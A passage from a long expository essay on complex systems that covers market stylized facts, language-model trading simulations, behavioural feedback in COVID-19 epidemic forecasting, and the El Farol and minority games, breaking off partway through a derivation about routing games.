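An order can cause a price spike if few offers are waiting. Suppose sellers offer 100 shares at $10.00 and 100 at $10.01, and the next offer is at $10.50. An order to buy 250 shares immediately would use up the first two offers and take the price to $10.50. The spikes became more frequent during financial crises, when such large orders are more likely. After fewer than 40% of the spikes, the price recovered completely within the next 100 trades.

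This weakens the case that feedback between programs caused the spikes, but algorithms may still have been responsible, since a program could have sent the large order or withdrawn the offers that would have absorbed it. Preventing the spikes would require knowing which of these happened, and price records alone may not be enough to determine that.

The spikes are compatible with all eight facts that Ratliff-Crain and colleagues confirmed. If anything, they make the tails heavier. A regulator who checked only whether the stylized facts still held could therefore miss a new kind of event. The researchers suggest extreme price events as one possible addition to the list.

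### Markets of language models

Researchers have begun to run simulated markets in which language models trade. *TwinMarket* (2025) describes one in which the models have beliefs and goals and read a social media feed. Returns in this market had heavy tails and volatility clustering, and the simulation also reproduced the leverage effect and the relation between volume and returns.

*Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) mixed language-model traders with conventional rule-based ones and found the stylized facts regardless of the number of language-model traders, so those facts don't show that the language models trade realistically. The language-model traders did add another pattern found in real markets, linked to how close a price is to its all-time high, that the rule-based traders had not produced on their own.

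Itkin tested more directly what the traders contribute. He recorded trading decisions by two language models, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, and fitted a simple stand-in to them. Like human investors, the stand-in followed trends, copied its peers and tended to sell after making a profit. But in a simulated market where orders had a moderate effect on the price, returns had almost no excess kurtosis. When Itkin increased the effect of orders on the price and kept the stand-in's response rule the same, excess kurtosis rose above 7.

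The reason is probably a feedback similar to the one in the magnet. Suppose every 1% rise in the price leads traders to buy, which raises the price by a further *k*%, which leads to more buying, and so on. If *k* is 0.5, an initial rise of 1% becomes 2% in total. If *k* is 0.9, it becomes 10%, and if *k* is 1 or more, the rise continues until something else stops it. The value of *k* depends on how strongly traders react to prices and how strongly prices react to orders. Itkin questioned the traders, which could measure only how strongly they react to prices.

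This is a problem for the claim that measured response rules can replace knowledge of internal mechanisms, but looking inside the language models would not solve it. The missing quantity is a property of the market, and researchers could measure it from orders and prices, as Sato and Kanazawa did in Tokyo.

Experimental markets where the asset's true value is known provide a harder test, because human traders in them often produce bubbles and crashes. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments with language models, using the same model for every trader in some markets and a mix of models in others. The models varied less in strategy than people do and did not reliably produce large bubbles. Since TwinMarket did reproduce heavy tails and volatility clustering, a simulation of human traders could pass the usual statistical checks and still be misleading about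 bubbles. If language models replaced people in real markets, bubbles might become rarer even if the other statistical patterns stayed the same, though laboratory markets are too small and simple to settle this.

### What survival proves

Very different models produce the same stylized facts. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) lists several such models from the 1990s and early 2000s, including one in which some traders follow trends and others compare the price with an estimate of a stock's real value. *Classifying and Clustering Trading Agents* (2025) reports heavy tails and long-lasting volatility in a market of simple rule-based traders. A speculation game by Kei Katahira and colleagues reproduces ten of the eleven facts.

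A model may be able to reproduce market patterns without representing traders. In *Universal Behavior of Extreme Price Movements in Stock Markets*, Fuentes, Gerig and Vicente (2009) started from a standard random model of prices and let its volatility vary slowly over time. This was enough to match the frequency of price changes of different sizes, including extreme ones, in data from three stock markets.

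The calm and stormy market can show why if we replace its fixed moves with normally distributed returns that have a standard deviation of 1% on calm days and 3% on stormy days. If half of all days are stormy, the overall standard deviation is about 2.2%. A normal distribution with that standard deviation would produce a move of more than 10% about once in 130,000 days. The mixture produces one about once in 2,300 days, nearly all of them stormy, without any herding or panic in the model. The model does not explain why volatility varies, which may depend a great deal on the traders.

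This gives macro-level theories some support. If people, simple programs, language models and a random process can all generate the same patterns, the patterns depend on few details of the components, and we should expect them to survive when the components change. For the same reason, their survival is weak evidence that nothing important has changed. Most of the patterns survived even though exponents changed, lags disappeared and a new kind of price spike appeared.

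The facts also support only some uses of a theory. In the calm and stormy market with fixed moves, tomorrow's move has a 90% chance of being 3% if today was stormy, compared with 10% if today was calm. That helps a bank decide how much money to keep in reserve. But the move is as likely to be up as down, and none of Cont's eleven facts predicts the direction of real prices either. Nor do they predict what would happen if a regulator slowed trading down or banned a type of order, because a model with herding traders and a model with no traders can fit the same returns but predict different effects from the ban.

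## Why did epidemic forecasts fail when people changed their behaviour?

The stock market kept most of its statistical patterns even though many of its traders were replaced. In an epidemic the same people remain, but they change how they live when they hear how many others are dying. During the COVID-19 pandemic this helped to ruin many forecasts, with errors in both directions. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) recount in *Enhancing long-term forecasting* that some early models predicted millions of deaths in the United States within a few months, while others predicted that the epidemic there would end by May 2020.

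### The basic model

The standard theory of epidemics goes back to William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick in 1927. It divides a population into three groups. *S* is the share of people who are susceptible, *I* is the share who are infected, and *R* is the share who have recovered or died and can't catch the disease again. These shares change as follows:

d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI* − γ*I*

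d*R*/d*t* = γ*I*

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and γ is the rate at which infected people stop being infectious. If someone infects one person every four days and stays infectious for ten days, β is 0.25 and γ is 0.1. The basic reproduction number, *R*₀ = β/γ, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. In this example, it is 2.5.

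Infections grow as long as *R*₀*S* is greater than 1. With *R*₀ = 2.5, they peak when *S* has fallen to 0.4, a point known as herd immunity. But 23% of the population is infected at that moment, and these people go on to infect others. To find the total, divide the first equation by the third:

d*S*/d*R* = −*R*₀*S*, so *S* = e^(−*R*₀*R*)

if almost everyone was susceptible at the start. When the epidemic is over, nobody is infected. If *z* is the share of people who ever caught the disease, then *R* = *z* and *S* = 1 − *z*, which gives the final-size equation:

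*z* = 1 − e^(−*R*₀*z*).

For *R*₀ = 2.5, the solution is about 89%. For *R*₀ = 1.5 it is 58%.

The model leaves out almost everything about individuals, including their age, household and job. It assumes everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, so it is a mean-field model, like the one for magnets. The final size depends on β and γ only through their ratio, so a disease that spreads twice as fast but lasts half as long infects the same share of people. The common SEIR model adds a group of "exposed" people (the E), who have caught the disease but can't yet pass it on. This delays the epidemic without changing its final size.

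Some of the omitted details do matter. The most sociable people tend to catch a disease first, after which it spreads more slowly than the model predicts, much as group B's leaving rate fell once the restless agents had gone. A forecaster can partly correct for this by fitting β to the data. Jadbabaie, Sarker and Shah (2023) write in *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19* that simple models have successfully forecast seasonal influenza, smallpox and H1N1 influenza. They argue that COVID-19 was different because people reacted to it much more. If most people carry on as usual during an outbreak, β stays roughly constant and the model may forecast the outbreak well.

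### What happens when people respond to deaths

Behavioural feedback is a change in people's conduct caused by the state of the epidemic, which then changes the epidemic. A simple way to include it is to let contacts fall as recent deaths rise. If *D* is the number of deaths per day and *k* measures how strongly people react, transmission falls from β to β/(1 + *kD*). Each infected person then infects, on average,

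*R*₀*S*/(1 + *kD*)

others. Early in the epidemic *S* is close to 1, so infections stop growing when 1 + *kD* = *R*₀, or

*kD* = *R*₀ − 1.

Suppose a country has 10 million people, the disease kills 1% of those it infects, and *R*₀ is 2.5. People halve their contacts when there are 50 deaths a day, so *k* = 1/50. Deaths then level off at 75 a day, because the epidemic shrinks at 100 deaths a day, when each infected person infects only 0.83 others, and grows at 50, when each infects 1.25. If people didn't react, deaths would peak at about 2,300 a day.

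At 75 deaths a day, 7,500 people catch the disease daily, which is less than 0.1% of the population. Deaths fall slowly from this plateau as people become immune, but it takes nearly 11 months for a fifth of the population to catch the disease, and there are still 50 deaths a day by then. Most people are still susceptible after deaths peak, so the epidemic would grow again if they resumed their normal lives.

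The formula also implies that if a new treatment halved the fatality rate, people would relax their precautions until deaths returned to 75 a day, and twice as many people would catch the disease. Real people also respond to case numbers and hospital admissions, so the effect would probably be weaker, but a forecaster who assumed constant behaviour would miss it altogether.

*Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks* (Weitz, Park and colleagues, 2020) derives the plateau from a slightly more general formula. It also examines deaths in 17 US states and finds that in many of them deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen. This contradicted early forecasts that influenced US policy. In those forecasts, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) assumed that deaths would fall as quickly as they had risen, so if the peak was two weeks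 away, deaths would return to their current level in four weeks.

The plateau would also explain a pattern that Andrew Atkeson, Karen Kopecky and Tao Zha reported in 2020. In the countries and US states they studied, daily deaths at first grew at very different rates. Within about a month of the first few dozen deaths in each place, growth had fallen close to zero, and it then stayed around or below zero almost everywhere. The basic model does not explain why growth rates would become so similar in regions with different policies and levels of immunity.

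Delays turn the plateau into waves because people die weeks after they catch the disease, so the public is always responding to old infections. Weitz and colleagues found that the waves grew as they lengthened the time between hospital admission and death from 7 days to 28. The same mechanism made the traffic forecasts swing between an empty road and a jammed one.

But the simplest version of the feedback doesn't match what people did. If people responded only to current deaths, they would have been most cautious when deaths peaked. Using Google's data on people's movements, Weitz and colleagues found that in most states people had begun to go out more before the peak. Their model could reproduce this when they added fatigue with staying at home and lasting precautions, such as masks, that make each contact safer. This is a reasonable repair, but it means that *k* isn't a constant, because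 the way the public responded to deaths changed within months.

### Which models forecast well

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a university laboratory set up a hub where research groups submitted weekly forecasts. Rahmandad and colleagues used these forecasts to find out which features of a model go with accuracy. They analysed 490,210 forecasts of weekly deaths, made with 61 models between April 2020 and March 2021. The forecasts covered 57 locations and extended up to 20 weeks ahead.

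In the first few weeks of a forecast, models that extrapolated curves or used machine learning did better than most mechanistic models, which are based on how infection spreads. Beyond four or five weeks, most mechanistic models did better. As a group, mechanistic models that reset their estimates of current infections to match the latest data before each forecast did best at both short and long range.

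These are only correlations, and a good modelling team may do many things well at once. Rahmandad and colleagues therefore built a simple model, SEIRb, from the features that seemed to help, then removed them one at a time. It has four groups of people (susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed) and a transmission rate of

β₀*w*/(1 + α*f*)^*c*,

where *w* is the effect of weather, *f* is the death rate as people perceive it after a delay, and α and *c* describe how strongly they react. This is the formula for the plateau with an exponent, a delay and the weather added. For each of 46 dates, they fitted the model to earlier data and forecast deaths in 53 states and territories for up to 20 weeks.

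Removing the response to deaths worsened SEIRb's forecasts the most, leaving it less accurate than most models on the hub. With that response included, SEIRb beat the median of all the models' forecasts, which is usually hard to beat, and ranked second for forecasts more than five weeks ahead. Resetting helped only for about the first eight weeks, and the weather mattered more at longer range.

Rahmandad and colleagues acknowledge that SEIRb had an advantage over its competitors, because they designed it after seeing how the pandemic had gone. This hindsight matters less when comparing SEIRb with and without feedback, since they had it when designing both versions. Their data also end before the Delta variant and the main effects of vaccination, which would have required additions to the model.

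A much cruder forecast, that future deaths would equal the most recent figure, beat many of the models on the hub. It did well because behavioural feedback keeps pulling the number of people each infected person infects back towards 1, and at exactly 1 the number of deaths doesn't change. The best models beat it at every range, but their lead stopped growing after about 12 weeks.

### Too many deaths, too little contagion

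In *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021) looked beyond the United States. They screened 386 models and found only seven that covered at least five countries and had published dated forecasts that anyone could check. Friedman and colleagues belong to the IHME team, whose model was one of the seven.

Friedman and colleagues found that models based on transmission tended to predict too many deaths. The Imperial College London model, for instance, often overestimated deaths substantially even within the first four weeks. They attribute this to such models allowing infections to keep doubling, whereas in reality individuals and governments soon react. But three of the models released in October 2020 underestimated deaths by 9–10% six weeks ahead, and many models missed the winter surge because they did not account for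 seasonality.

For models released in October, the median error in cumulative deaths was 1% after one week and 27% after 12. Cumulative deaths include everyone who died before the forecast, so the error can be small even when the forecast of new deaths is far off. If a country has had 10,000 deaths and a model predicts 2,000 more when only 1,000 occur, its forecast of new deaths is double the actual number, but its error in the cumulative total is only 9%. The timing of peaks was harder to predict, with a typical error of 29 days eight weeks ahead.

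Leaving out behaviour also distorts what researchers learn about the disease itself. In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) fitted four models to daily deaths in 19 US states and the District of Columbia from March to July 2020. One model had a constant transmission rate. In the other three, transmission fell as deaths rose, with a different formula in each. The models that included behaviour fitted better in at least 18 of the 20 places.

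The constant-rate model gave a lower *R*₀ in all 20 places. The median difference from the behavioural formula that fitted best overall was 1.26, which is large when *R*₀ is around 2 or 3. The estimate is lower because one transmission rate has to account for both the fast spread before people reacted and the slow spread afterwards, so it falls between the two. Yet the constant-rate model also predicted that more people would be infected in total, by a median of 3 percentage points and at most 8. In that model an epidemic can end only when too few susceptible people are left, whereas caution can end a real wave sooner.

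Pant and colleagues checked this with artificial data from a behavioural model whose true values they knew. The constant-rate model again underestimated *R*₀ and overestimated the final size, and both errors grew as the simulated people reacted more strongly. Pant and colleagues also prove that, for any given *R*₀, feedback of this kind never increases the final size. The theorem alone doesn't establish the paradox, because it compares models with the same *R*₀ and the fitted models have different ones. A lower *R*₀ by itself would reduce the final size, so the simulations are better evidence that the overestimate of infections is real.

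The behavioural models should usually fit actual deaths at least as well as the constant-rate model, because they include it as a special case and have an extra parameter. Their better fit is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Pant and colleagues used a method that partly accounts for this, but they didn't test forecasts. They also left out 31 locations, including those where deaths stayed high after the peak. That made it easier to fit a single wave, but it removed places where the feedback should be most visible.

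Death counts can be a poor guide to how people behaved. People in New York changed their lives dramatically, yet deaths there rose and fell almost symmetrically and the constant-rate model fitted better. Pant and colleagues note that a sharp decline can mean either that people hardly reacted or that they reacted so fast that they cut transmission almost at once.

### Forecasts that change the epidemic

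A forecast of many deaths can make people more careful. Alessandro Vespignani, an epidemic modeller, contrasts this with the weather in an article from Northeastern University (2025): "If we all open an umbrella, it will rain anyway." An epidemic forecast is therefore performative, like the bank's prediction of defaults, but it usually makes the predicted outcome less likely.

Record and Pershing (2020) simulated this with the basic model in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*. In one version, people reduced their contacts according to the current number of infections, and in the other, according to a continually updated forecast of the peak. Responding to current infections lowered the peak by about 8%, and responding to the forecast lowered it by about 12%. The forecast also gave people more time to adjust. When adjusting took about ten time units, responding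 to current infections made almost no difference, but responding to the forecast still achieved most of its benefit.

Record and Pershing then made the forecast wrong on purpose. If people reacted quickly enough, an exaggerated forecast lowered the peak further than an accurate one, and a forecast that was too low raised it. These results follow from the response that they assumed, so the percentages are of little use for predicting any real epidemic. The direction of the effect is plausible, however, and it gives forecasters an awkward incentive to exaggerate. Record and Pershing add that trust builds up over a series of forecasts. People who have heard several false alarms may ignore the next one, which the simulation doesn't include.

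The traffic forecast of 12 minutes comes true once people have reacted to it. A forecast like that would be hard to find in an epidemic, because the mobility data suggest that even people's response to deaths was not very stable.

### Failed forecasts and averted scenarios

Some of the best-known failures were projections, which describe what would happen under a stated condition, rather than forecasts. In March 2020 Imperial College published projections in which millions of people died if nobody practised social distancing. As Record and Pershing describe, the British and American governments took significant national action only after these were published, and the epidemic then departed from the worst case. The outcome can't refute a projection if its condition doesn't hold.

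In September 2014 the CDC estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported ones, without further measures or changes in behaviour. The whole West African epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases. But the CDC had also calculated that the epidemic would be almost over by January if about 70% of patients received care in settings where they were unlikely to infect others. The low total therefore doesn't show whether the model was right. To test it, someone would have to run the model with the measures and changes in behaviour that actually occurred and compare the result with the actual number of cases.

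A projection labelled a scenario is still open to criticism, because readers easily confuse "nobody changes their behaviour" with "the government does nothing". In the country of 10 million, the disease kills about 89,000 people if nobody reacts, mostly within a few months. If the government does nothing but people respond to deaths on their own, about 22,000 die in the first year of the plateau. A minister who compared a lockdown with the first figure would greatly exaggerate how many deaths the lockdown prevented that year.

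Friedman and colleagues argue that policy decisions depend on the predicted difference between two scenarios, such as schools open and schools closed, and that a model can get this difference wrong even if its ordinary forecasts are good. The difference is very hard to check because only one of the scenarios happens. They suggest comparing several groups' scenarios and favouring groups whose ordinary forecasts have done well. This is a sensible practical rule, but a model can do well for months simply because behaviour is not changing much.

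### Do behavioural models predict, or only fit afterwards?

The best evidence would be forecasts published before the outcome was known, and the hub provides a little of this. Rahmandad and colleagues found only one model on it, a later version of IHME's, that changed its transmission rate as its predicted deaths rose. In that model's main scenario, governments imposed restrictions when predicted deaths passed 8 per million people per day and later lifted them. It was one of the two best long-range models. The other, by the independent forecaster Youyang Gu, had no such rule and did about as well by extrapolating from past transmission. So real-time forecasts are compatible with a large benefit from feedback, but one model isn't enough to establish it.

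The remaining comparisons are retrospective. Researchers hide the later data from the model, but they already know what kind of pandemic it was. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) compared three behavioural models on the first wave. One took changes in contacts from mobility data, while the other two calculated them from the state of the epidemic. Across nine regions, the models that calculated behaviour often matched or beat the one that used mobility data, both in fitting past data and in forecasting unseen data, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Epidemic modelling and the challenge of accounting for human behaviour*.

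Mobility data record what people did, but a forecaster still has to guess what they will do next. *Behavior-driven forecasts of neighborhood-level COVID-19 spread in New York City*, for example, describes forecasts that held movement and indoor contacts at their latest values. This may be a good approximation over one week, but over three months a rough formula for how people respond to deaths may be more useful than exact data on where they went last week.

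Jadbabaie and colleagues reduced the idea to three parameters. In their model, people continually adjust their level of contact rather than choosing it according to the number of cases. They reduce contact faster when cases are high and when cases are rising quickly, and the third parameter covers a constant tendency to increase or reduce contact. For US states, the model predicted cases one, three and four weeks ahead about as well as the CDC's ensemble, which combined at least 30 models. It also implied that cases would settle at a level above zero, because people stop reducing contact once cases are low enough.

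*Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) makes the most direct long-range comparison of forecasts with and without behavioural feedback. It fits both versions of a seasonal SEIR model to 120 days of data, then forecasts the following months. Feedback substantially reduced the errors in Texas, Arizona and California, and the typical error over 60 days in Arizona fell by 56%. But in one comparison over 90 days, the model without feedback was slightly better, with an error of 0.000402 against 0.000428. A handful of states in one pandemic is too little evidence to estimate how often to expect each result.

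A newer approach is to ask a language model how people will behave. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini receives recent hospital admissions and current policies, and its answers set how much people mix in the epidemic model. That model then predicts the next week's admissions, which go into the next prompt, and so on for four weeks. The researchers gave the language model no admissions data from after the forecast date. However, its training text comes from after the worst of the pandemic, so its answers may partly reflect what happened, and a new epidemic would be a fairer test.

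Behavioural models are also probably least reliable early in an epidemic, when people need them most. In *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024) generated 100 artificial epidemics with SEIRb, then tried to recover the values they had put in. Even with the correct model and perfect death counts, their estimates of how people respond were biased when they used only first-wave data. The public's reaction lags behind the risk by about the length of a wave, so early data contain little of it. The model without behaviour fitted the early data well but made large errors after the first peak, so a good fit in the first two months doesn't justify leaving behaviour out.

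Osi and Ghaffarzadegan found that a small amount of data on people's contacts greatly improved the early estimates, though it helped less as the epidemic went on. This is another case where measuring a response directly is better than inferring it from the total, although their measurement was itself an average over the population.

The evidence so far suggests that including behavioural feedback improves forecasts as well as fits, most clearly beyond the first month. The improvement came from adding one relation between aggregates, which makes transmission depend on recent deaths. SEIRb does not model individuals, and it leaves out age, travel, hospitals and vaccines. Rahmandad and colleagues re-estimated a handful of parameters for each state at each forecast date, which allowed for some change in how people responded.

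Forecasters usually didn't need to know whether someone in Ohio stayed at home out of fear, because of an order, or because her workplace had closed, as long as the mix of reasons stayed the same. A governor who is thinking of lifting the order does need to know. If most people are staying in out of fear, lifting it will change little, but if they are staying in because of the order, infections may surge. Pant and colleagues point out that death counts alone can't distinguish these two cases.

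## Can adaptation create regularities as well as destroy them?

In the simplest model of an epidemic with behavioural feedback, people's reactions hold daily deaths near a plateau that a forecaster can calculate. So adaptation by a system's components doesn't by itself rule out a macro-level theory. The best-known example of adaptation producing a regularity comes from a thought experiment about a bar.

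### The El Farol problem

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) based a puzzle on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to the bar, without consulting each other and knowing only how many people came in past weeks. They enjoy the evening only if fewer than 60 come.

No forecast that everyone shares can be right. If everybody expects 40 people to go, all 100 go, and if everybody expects 80, nobody does. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) explains that perfectly rational people with the same tools of analysis would all make the same decision, which would therefore be wrong.

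Arthur simulated people who use rules of thumb instead. One rule predicts the same attendance as last week, another the average of the last four weeks, and another the same attendance as five weeks ago. He gave each person a random selection of, say, 6 or 12 rules. Every week, each person acted on the rule that had been most accurate for them so far.

Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average always converged to 60. Suppose 70% of the rules in use predict a crowd for a while. Only about 30 people then go, which improves the record of rules that predict about 30, and people switch to those. Cycles disappear for a similar reason. If people expect a crowd because there was one three weeks ago, they stay at home, which breaks the cycle. Autocorrelation in stock returns disappears in much the same way.

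The average hardly depended on which rules Arthur used or how many each person had, as long as the predictions covered a reasonable range. If every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would always go. Damien Challet's *Shedding light on El Farol* shows that even simple automata with no intelligence can reach the bar's capacity.

Arthur expected much the same result if people could keep inventing more intelligent rules. But in 1999, David Fogel, Kumar Chellapilla and Peter Angeline let agents' predictive models evolve by variation and selection, and found that the system did not tend to settle into a long-term equilibrium. The regularity may therefore depend on agents choosing from a fixed set of rules.

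Attendance could also average 60 if 100 people came one week and 20 the next, but the bar would then alternate between overcrowded and two-thirds empty. Physicists turned to a simpler game to find out how large the fluctuations are.

### The minority game

Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced the minority game in 1997. An odd number of agents, *N*, each choose left or right, and those on the less crowded side win a point.

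Each agent chooses a side using strategies. A strategy is a table with one entry, left or right, for every possible record of the last *m* winning sides. With *m* = 2 there are four possible records, so a strategy has four entries and there are 2⁴ = 16 different strategies. At the start, each agent draws a few strategies at random, usually two, and keeps them for the whole game. A strategy earns a point whenever its entry for the current record matches the winning side, even if the agent didn't use it. The agent follows its highest-scoring strategy and breaks ties by tossing a coin.

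Suppose five agents play with *m* = 2, and right won the round before last while left won the last one. All five look up the entry for "right, then left":

| Agent | First strategy | Second strategy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right (4 points) | Left (4 points) | Right, by coin toss |
| 2 | Left (2 points) | Right (5 points) | Right |
| 3 | Left (4 points) | Left (1 point) | Left |
| 4 | Right (2 points) | Left (3 points) | Left |
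| 5 | Right (5 points) | Right (3 points) | Right |

Only two agents chose left, so left wins, and agents 3 and 4 get a point. Every strategy with the entry "left" also gains a point. Agent 1's second strategy now leads 5 to 4, so agent 1 will use it in the next round. The record is now "left, then left", so every agent will look up a different entry from the one it just used.

Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated games with 11 to 1,001 agents. About half of the agents choose each side on average, so they measured the variance σ² of the number on one side. A small variance means that the minority is usually close to half and many agents win. If all agents tossed coins, σ² would be *N*/4, and the variance per agent, σ²/*N*, would be 0.25. In the game, σ²/*N* depends almost entirely on the ratio

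*z* = 2^*m* / *N*.

For instance, 101 agents with *m* = 6 and 201 agents with *m* = 7 have ratios of 0.63 and 0.64, so they should have nearly the same variance per agent. The variance is lowest when the ratio *z* is about 0.5, where the agents do better than they would by tossing coins, even though nobody coordinates them. At higher ratios they gradually approach the coin-tossing level, and at much lower ratios they do far worse.

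They do worse because there are too few different strategies for the number of agents. Suppose a particular record comes up and right wins. Every strategy with "right" as its entry for that record gains a point. About 75% of agents have at least one such strategy, and most of them will use it the next time the record comes up. With 1,001 agents, around 750 choose right, and left wins easily. The strategies with "left" then gain a point too, which cancels the difference, and the process starts again.

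At these low ratios, the last *m* winners contain no information about the next one. In games with 101 agents and *m* = 4, the right side won about half the time after each of the 16 possible sequences of four winners. Competition among the agents had removed the patterns they could use by looking back four rounds, but knowing the fifth past winner as well still helped to predict the next.

### What the agents need to share

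In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna (1999) replaced the true record with a random one, made up afresh each round and shown to every agent. With 101 agents, the variance was the same as before for every *m* he tried. But when he gave each agent a different made-up record, the agents did no better or worse than by tossing coins. The agents therefore coordinate, or crowd together, because they all respond to the same signal, whether or not it is true.

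Later work corrected part of this. *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* finds that the two versions are similar but differ by a calculable amount. In *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game*, Ho, Man and colleagues simulated up to about 3,000 agents and found that the true record affects the variance when *z* is low.

Agents built on the same language model may share a way of reasoning as well as a signal. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%, although the comparison between model sizes wasn't fully controlled. By comparison, three agents sharing one unit would overload it 26% of the time if each requested it independently with probability 1/3.

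But that baseline is very cautious. Agents also scored a point for staying out of an overloaded round. With three agents and one unit, requesting and staying out have the same expected score when each agent requests half the time, which overloads 50% of rounds. The smaller models' result may therefore reflect the scoring more than similar reasoning. The larger models' result is harder to explain this way.

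Ilami and Heydari (2026) offer more direct evidence about shared signals in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*. They ran the El Farol game with ten copies of one small language model and varied how many of the others' past choices each copy could see. The group tended to do worse when its members saw more, because their attendance became synchronized. In games where agents benefit from doing the same thing, seeing more tended to help or make no difference.

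### Why physicists could solve a game of learners

Each agent in the minority game switches among a fixed set of strategies drawn at random at the start. These strategies play the same role as the frozen impurities in a spin glass, a type of disordered magnet that physicists already had mathematical tools to study. Each agent also responds only to a record that all the agents produce together, which makes the game a mean-field model, as *Anomalous fluctuations in Minority Games and related multi-agent models of financial markets* points out.

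Learning also pushes the game in a definite direction. Let *A* be the number of agents on the right minus the number on the left, and let ⟨*A*|μ⟩ be its average after the record μ. With *P* possible records, define

*H* = (1/*P*) Σ<sub>μ</sub> ⟨*A*|μ⟩².

If the right side has on average 10 more agents than the left after half the records and 10 fewer after the other half, *H* is 100, even though the overall average of *A* is zero. An agent could do better by choosing left after the first kind of record and right after the second. As agents learn to do this, *H* falls.

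Challet, Marsili and Zecchina showed in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents* that agents who each pursue their own points end up minimizing a single function of the whole system. The minimum of this function describes the long-run state of the game, according to *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*. Physicists can calculate this minimum without following any individual agent, much as they calculate the lowest-energy state of a magnet.

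The theory is weaker at low ratios. *H* can be zero even when the crowd swings heavily between left and right, because the swings cancel in the average. The size of the swings also depends on which strategies the agents happened to draw. Savit and colleagues ran the game with 101 agents 32 times for each value of *m*, and σ varied widely between runs when *m* was below 6. The spread between runs grows in proportion to *N*, so a larger population doesn't average it away.

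The theorist also has to know the learning rule, which all agents share and never change. Savit and colleagues warn that agents who could discover new strategies might behave very differently. They suspect that some kinds of evolution would move the system towards the best ratio, which is more optimistic than Fogel and colleagues' simulation results. The result probably depends on how agents find new strategies.

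### When learning never settles

The minority game has many players but only two moves. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, studied two players with 50 moves each. They drew the payoff for every pair of moves at random and then kept the payoffs fixed. Each player has a score *Q*<sub>i</sub> for every move *i* and updates it after each step:

new *Q*<sub>i</sub> = (1 − α) × old *Q*<sub>i</sub> + the average payoff that move *i* would have earned.

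The player then chooses move *i* with probability proportional to e^(β*Q*<sub>i</sub>). α is how quickly players forget, and β is how strongly they favour high-scoring moves. Experimental economists have found that rules of this kind describe fairly well how people learn simple games.

Suppose one move earns 1 point more per step than another. Its lead in score builds up to 1/α, so the player chooses it over the other move at odds of e^(β/α) to 1. These odds are 1.6 to 1 when β/α is 0.5 and 148 to 1 when it is 5. At 148 to 1, the player uses the move almost all the time, so the opponent adapts and the move may stop being a good one.

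The outcome also depends on how the players' interests are related. Galla and Farmer measured this with a number Γ, which is −1 if one player wins whatever the other loses and 0 if their payoffs are unrelated. Players with short memories in games close to Γ = −1 settled on fixed strategies, but players with long memories in games closer to Γ = 0 often never settled. Some cycled, and others played chaotically, meaning that tiny differences at the start led to completely different play later. In the most chaotic games, a move might be very likely for a while and then have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷².

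Experiments suggest that people's ratio of α to β is about 0.03, although it varies a lot between games. That could put people in the chaotic region, but those experiments used games with only a few moves.

More players make chaos more likely. For unrelated payoffs and a very large number of moves, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated that *p* players settle only if

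α/β > √(e(*p* − 1)).

If α/β is 3, four players settle but five don't. If the players' interests conflict, they fail to settle at any ratio once there are enough of them. If their interests are aligned and their memories are long, there are many stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on where they start. The evidence for large groups is almost entirely mathematical, because large games are hard to simulate. A game with ten players and ten moves each has 100 billion payoffs. The simulations that tested the boundary between settling and not settling had at most five players.

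Sanders and colleagues compare their aim to the Reynolds number, which engineers use to judge whether a flow is likely to be turbulent without predicting the path of any drop. Similarly, α/β, Γ and the number of players indicate whether learning is likely to settle.

Some statistical patterns also persist in the chaotic region. Changes in the players' total payoff have heavy tails and clustered volatility, as stock returns do, and the clustering is stronger with more than two players. But these patterns come from simulations, and Galla and Farmer saw no promising way to calculate what happens in the chaotic region. The patterns also don't show which move a player will favour next.

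### Chaotic traffic with a predictable average

In these random games, a player's payoff depends on the exact combination of everyone's moves, whereas at the bar, one more visitor always makes going less attractive. That difference might explain why only the bar has a predictable average, but the two cases also differ in how the agents learn. Traffic models allow a cleaner test because they combine the bar's crowding effect with chaotic learning.

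In *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019), drivers choose between two roads, each of which gets slower as more people use it. They all learn by the same rule, which shifts traffic away from the slower road. When there are enough drivers, each correction overshoots and the traffic can become chaotic. Yet the long-run average share of drivers on each road is exactly the equilibrium share, at which both roads take equally long.

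The reason is short enough to give here. Let *x* be the share of drivers on the first road, and let *L* = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which rises as that road becomes more popular. In a common form of the learning rule, *L* changes each day by

ε × (delay on the second road − delay on the first road),

where ε is the speed of learning. Adding up these changes over *T* days gives

average difference in delay = (*L*<sub>T</sub> − *L*<sub>0</sub>)/(ε*T*).

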